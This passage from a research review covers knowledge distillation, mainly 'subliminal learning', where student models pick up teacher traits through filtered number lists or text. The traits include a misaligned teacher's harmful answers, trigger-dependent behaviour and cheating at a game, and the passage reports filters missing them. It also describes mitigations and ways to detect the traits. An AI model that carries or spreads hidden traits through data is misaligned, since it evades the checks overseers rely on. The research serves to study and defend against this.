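| Ordinary distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Repeated distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
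| Teacher weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

Better data helped most by every measure, which fits the evidence that shortcuts often come from the distillation data. Initializing the student with the teacher's weights helped least, perhaps because a smaller student can copy only some of the teacher's layers.

The last column has the same problem as before, since every figure is larger than the sum of the other two. The table also reports only differences. These would shrink if the teacher got worse too, and better data changed the teacher as well as the student. The students' own scores on the shortcut tests would be stronger evidence.

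### Weighting by the teacher's invariance

Kannangara and Dutta weight examples by how consistently the teacher answers them. A language model first writes five paraphrases of each training example, changing features such as style, sentence structure and length but keeping the meaning and label. The teacher then processes all six versions. Let D be the average distance between its predictions over all pairs of versions. The example's weight is

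w = exp(−D/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the method penalises inconsistency. With τ = 1, an example on which the teacher's predictions never change has a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. After rescaling the weights to average 1 in each batch, the method multiplies the distillation loss by them. It leaves the loss on the true labels unchanged, so the student relies more on the label when the teacher is inconsistent.

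The students were small DeBERTa and Qwen2.5 models. The table compares ordinary distillation, distillation with the paraphrases but equal weights, and the full method. Figures for the first two tests are accuracy in percent. The others are F1 scores, which measure how much the student's answer overlaps with the correct one. Only MNLI and SQuAD-v2 resemble the training data.

| Student and test | Ordinary | Paraphrases | Paraphrases and weights |
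|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 82.02 | 85.31 | 84.66 |
| DeBERTa, HANS | 52.34 | 60.95 | 61.45 |
| DeBERTa, SQuAD-v2 | 70.64 | 51.50 | 51.40 |
| DeBERTa, Natural Questions | 28.23 | 51.93 | 52.06 |
| Qwen, MNLI | 81.88 | 82.48 | 83.21 |
| Qwen, HANS | 51.69 | 52.79 | 54.95 |
| Qwen, SQuAD-v2 | 75.48 | 47.96 | 48.84 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 40.89 | 57.12 | 57.25 |

Most of the large gains came from the paraphrases. On HANS, they account for 8.6 points of the DeBERTa student's 9.1-point gain, and the remaining half point is smaller than the variation between runs. The weights improved results on all 16 tests with unfamiliar data, by about 1.6 points on average. Their effect may have been small because they were nearly equal. The effective sample size, which would be 100% with equal weights, was at least 95% in every task.

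The training that improved answers to unfamiliar questions also lowered the SQuAD-v2 score by 19 points for DeBERTa and 27 for Qwen. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data too far from the original. Someone who expects mostly familiar questions would do better with ordinary distillation.

They also prove that the weights reduce the share of the student's gradient that comes from the teacher's reactions to superficial changes. The proof assumes that these reactions average to zero across the versions of an example, and it excludes systematic bias in the data. This is a serious restriction because a teacher that always relies on the same shortcut can be perfectly consistent. If every paraphrase keeps a misleading "not", a teacher that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will give the same wrong answer six times, and the example will get the highest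 possible weight.

With the full method, the DeBERTa student's accuracy on HANS also rose with more data, from 51.98% with 5,000 examples to 52.40% with 8,000, 60.83% with 10,000 and 68.19% with 50,000. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts that a network will switch away from a shortcut once it has enough data. The jump between 8,000 and 10,000 examples resembles that switch, but this experiment did not test which features the student used.

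## Whether traits pass through data that do not show them

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can pick up a trait that its training examples do not show. A language model trained only on its teacher's lists of numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal, as the teacher did. They published the full study as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). Kannangara and Dutta changed what a student learned by changing its examples. Their approach assumes that a trait must appear in the examples in some form to reach the student, and the owl result is an exception.

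### A preference passed on through numbers

The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The teacher had a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, telling it that it loved owls. Cloud and colleagues had it continue lists of numbers 30,000 times. They discarded every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation or otherwise broke the format, which removed 23% to 38% of the answers, depending on the teacher. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, with no system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, chosen at random.

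They then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. It answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Four other animals and five trees gave similar results. Numbers from a teacher without a system prompt caused no comparable shift, and numbers from teachers with other favourites did not make the student choose owls more often. The effect therefore depends on the particular teacher, not on training with numbers in general.

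Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues made such a teacher from GPT-4.1 and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the numbers it generated. About 10% of its student's answers to neutral questions were harmful, compared with less than 1% for students of two control teachers trained on other code. When the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems instead, the figure was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed every wrong answer and anything that another model rated as suspicious.

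Several results make it unlikely that the filters missed a hidden reference to owls. A language model asked to identify the teacher's trait from the numbers did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 nano did not come to prefer the animal when given the same numbers in its prompt, even all of them at once. Numbers from one model also usually had no effect on a different model, though a reference with an ordinary meaning should have affected it too.

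### A classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten logits for the digits and 50 extra logits with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits in the usual way, ignoring the extra logits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's extra logits, on images of random noise. It classified digits with high accuracy even though it had never trained on digit images or their labels.

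The extra logits depend on the same hidden layers as the digit logits, so training the teacher on digits changed them too. To reproduce those changes, the student had to change its hidden layers in a similar way. The more extra logits it had to match, the closer its accuracy came to the teacher's.

A student with different random weights learned nothing useful about digits unless it had first been trained to imitate the teacher's initial extra logits. With only three extra logits, accuracy after this training levelled off at about 37%, compared with 10% for guessing.

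### Why a common starting point matters

For a small change to the teacher, the effect follows from a short calculation. Let θ be the weights from which both networks start and f(θ) the list of their outputs on the distillation data. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. (The Jacobians matched in distillation are derivatives with respect to the inputs.) If the teacher's weights are θ + D and D is small, then

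teacher's outputs ≈ f(θ) + JD

The student's outputs are f(θ), so they differ from the teacher's by JD. The gradient of half the squared error is −JᵀJD, and a training step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJD

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Dᵀ(η JᵀJD) = η ‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. They affect only J.

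Suppose the teacher's change D came from a gradient step on some loss L, such as one that rewards answering "owl", so that D = −ε∇L. To first order, the student's step lowers L by (η/ε)‖JD‖². The student gets better at answering "owl" even though its own loss has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues prove this for students trained with squared error or cross-entropy.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, both starting at zero. Its "number" output is w₁ + w₂ and its "owl" output is w₁. Training on owls changes the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0), which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student that trains only on the number output, with η = 0.5, moves to (0.05, 0.05). It now matches the teacher's number output and has half of the teacher's owl output.

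The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If JD is zero, nothing passes to the student. The theorem also assumes one small step on the teacher's complete outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. It does not apply directly to a teacher that gets its preference from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student, so D is zero. However, Cloud and colleagues got similar results with teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning.

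If the two networks start from different weights, their derivative matrices, J_T for the teacher and J_S for the student, differ. The teacher's trait then contributes η J_SᵀJ_T D to the student's step, which can strengthen or weaken the trait in the student. For example, suppose another student's number output is w₂ − w₁. Training that raises this output by 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.05, 0.05), which lowers the owl output. So the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer between different models, but it doesn't rule it out.

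### Whether teacher and student must share an origin

Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer requires the teacher and student to have the same starting point or closely matched ones. Among four OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and these two reportedly began from the same weights. GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not reliably influence each other.

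In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared two open models, Qwen and OLMo. They measured how a preference changes a model's internal activity, then tested whether applying that change made text from a teacher with the same preference easier to predict. It usually did when the change and the text came from the same model, but OLMo's change made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. This suggests that the signal is specific to each model, but the researchers did not train a student of one model on the other's output.

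Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained such students in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. For each student model, they selected the 10,000 sequences out of 40,000 that best fitted the preference according to that model's own probabilities, which favoured transfer. The table shows the percentage of students' answers that were "owl".

| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
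|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe transfer as weaker between different models. It may be absent for most pairs, since Qwen and Llama answered "owl" about 1% of the time before any training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about whether a shared origin is necessary. They used small Pythia and OLMo models, for which they could vary the initial weights, the training text and its order separately. Some released Pythia models that were supposed to have different initial weights did not, so they trained replacements. They trained thousands of students with many training settings and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

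| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
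| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students exceeded all the controls than chance would explain. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 did, while chance would rarely produce more than 229.

These findings conflict with the claim that a common origin is necessary, but not with the other measurements. Tang and colleagues tested whether any transfer occurs across a wide range of settings, and Liu and colleagues compared averages over a few runs, where a rise of one or two points in a probability would be hard to detect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed such long training that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text. Pythia and OLMo divide text into tokens in similar ways, which may help preferences pass between them.

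In another experiment, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the probabilities covered animal names, so the teacher's outputs showed the trait even though the text did not. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between one pair of Pythia models of different sizes.

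A failed transfer between two particular models may also reveal little about either one. In the same kind of training, a teacher taken from early in Pythia's own training, after 2,000 steps, passed its preference to students from later stages, but teachers from later stages passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000.

### A direction, or a few telling tokens

One explanation is that the student learns to act as if it had the teacher's system prompt. Liu and colleagues measure how much more probable a teacher's answer is with the prompt than without it. Averaged over the teacher's own answers, the difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of one number from 10% to 12% and lowers that of all the others together from 90% to 88%. The average difference is only

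0.12 ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021

If the numbers are independent, however, 100,000 of them add up to about 210, which is overwhelming evidence for the prompt. A student can therefore reduce its loss by changing its activity the way the prompt would.

Blank and colleagues think this change is mostly a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They computed the teacher's vector as the average difference in activity with and without the prompt, and the student's as the average difference before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The effect of adding the vector to an untrained model also predicted preferences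 for which of 16 animals would transfer. For raccoons and giraffes, for example, neither adding the vector nor training on the teacher's numbers affected the model's stated preference.

Other researchers have looked for the signal in particular tokens. As Blank and colleagues recount, Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are "entangled" with an animal, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues then found that transfer continued without the entangled numbers. They traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. This account is compatible with a steering vector, because the student could learn the vector from those tokens.

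Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared such explanations by measuring how much each of 30 teacher traits changed the student's probability for each of the 30. Across 12 settings, the effect of adding the teacher's vector correlated with the measured transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, and similarity in how two traits changed the probabilities of all the numbers correlated with it at 0.28 to 0.72. The correlation was much lower, at −0.13 to 0.44, for a measure based only on entangled numbers.

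They also found that students often acquire a related trait. In 678 of 900 cases, the student's log-probability rose more for some other answer than for the teacher's preferred one. For example, a teacher that preferred "emerald" could raise the student's log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

The form of the signal seems to vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number occurred as often as in the originals. These retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling the teacher's numbers greatly weakened the effect, so order must matter there.

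### Learning a new ability

An animal preference is a simple trait that a short prompt can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested an ability the student could not already have. They created a small network with random weights that turned four numbers into four others, and fine-tuned a Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. They removed all text that contained digits or words related to the task, and trained the student, a copy of the original Qwen model, on the rest.

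The teacher's predictions had an R² (the share of the variation they explained) of 0.92, and the student's had an R² of 0.38. The best linear formula for the task scored 0.27, so the student had probably learned part of the random network's nonlinear behaviour. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

The student learned this only from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, excluding any that the filter would have removed. A student trained on the words the teacher actually chose scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

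A single steering vector does not fully account for this ability. Dubiński and colleagues optimised one directly for the task, and it scored 0.39 on inputs like those in the teacher's training but only 0.11 on a different kind of input, where the student scored 0.29.

Sampled text alone strengthened an ability the student already had. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher, which had been trained on that task. Other students partly acquired behaviour that depended on a trigger, or a tendency to cheat at a game.

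### How fragile the effect is

Small changes to training or testing can make the effect disappear. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the trait vanished when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Cloud and colleagues increased the effect in their tests for harmful answers by making the questions resemble the training prompts.

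Results also vary widely between traits and runs. In Liu and colleagues' main tests, Qwen students answered "whale" 48.1% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 29.7 points between runs. Llama students acquired the preference for owls but named each of the other four animals less than 1% of the time.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the method behind the original GPT results is unknown. Blank and colleagues also found transfer only with LoRA, and only with training algorithms that adapt the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights with ordinary gradient descent, so neither condition is necessary.

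The effect can be reduced without giving up distillation. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for moving away from the original model's predictions, strongly at first and less later. Across five models trained on numbers, the average rise in the probability of the teacher's preferred animal fell from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With worked maths solutions it fell from 3.3 to 0.9, while the average gain in maths accuracy barely changed (22.2 points instead of 23.0). Llama's gain, however, shrank by 7.3 points. Penalties applied late in training worked less well, and rewording the data often left the trait in place.

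Someone who knows which trait to look for can be more selective. Liu and colleagues track how far the student moves towards a chosen trait and penalise movement beyond a set limit. In Qwen, this reduced harmful answers from 29.5% to 6.4% without reducing accuracy on the number task.

Egan and colleagues try to find an unknown trait by training copies of one model on several different tasks written by the same teacher and comparing how the weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from learning the tasks should vary. Suppose the changes along a trait's direction are 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9, and those along a skill's direction are 2, 6 and 4. The skill has the larger average, 4 compared with 1, but dividing each average by the variance of the changes gives the trait the higher score, 200 compared with 1.5. In tests with animal preferences,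 removing the direction found this way suppressed the trait with almost no effect on the tasks. The method would miss a trait that the tasks require.

### What the data still limit

Data still limit what a student can learn in subliminal learning. In the calculation for a small change D, a student that trains until it matches the teacher's outputs acquires only the projection of D onto the directions in J. This is Phuong and Lampert's result for linear students, with the common starting weights in place of zero. In the two-weight example, the projection of (0.1, 0) onto (1, 1) is (0.05, 0.05). Giving the digit classifier more extra logits adds directions to J, which explains why it brought the student closer to its teacher.

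The data therefore still limit what the student can learn, but a person cannot find that limit by reading them. The limit depends on how the outputs change with the weights and on how much of the outputs the student receives. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned part of the random network from the teacher's probabilities but none of it from words sampled from the same teacher.

The student keeps its initial weights along directions that the data do not constrain. This fits the claim that distillation data can be consistent with several mechanisms, and it means that the student's initial weights help determine which one it learns. Their influence may not last through long training, since Stanton and colleagues' students came no closer to the teacher's outputs when they shared its initial weights. None of the experiments on subliminal learning tested whether sharing those weights would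 keep a student from adopting a shortcut in the distillation data, such as relying on the grass in the farm photographs.
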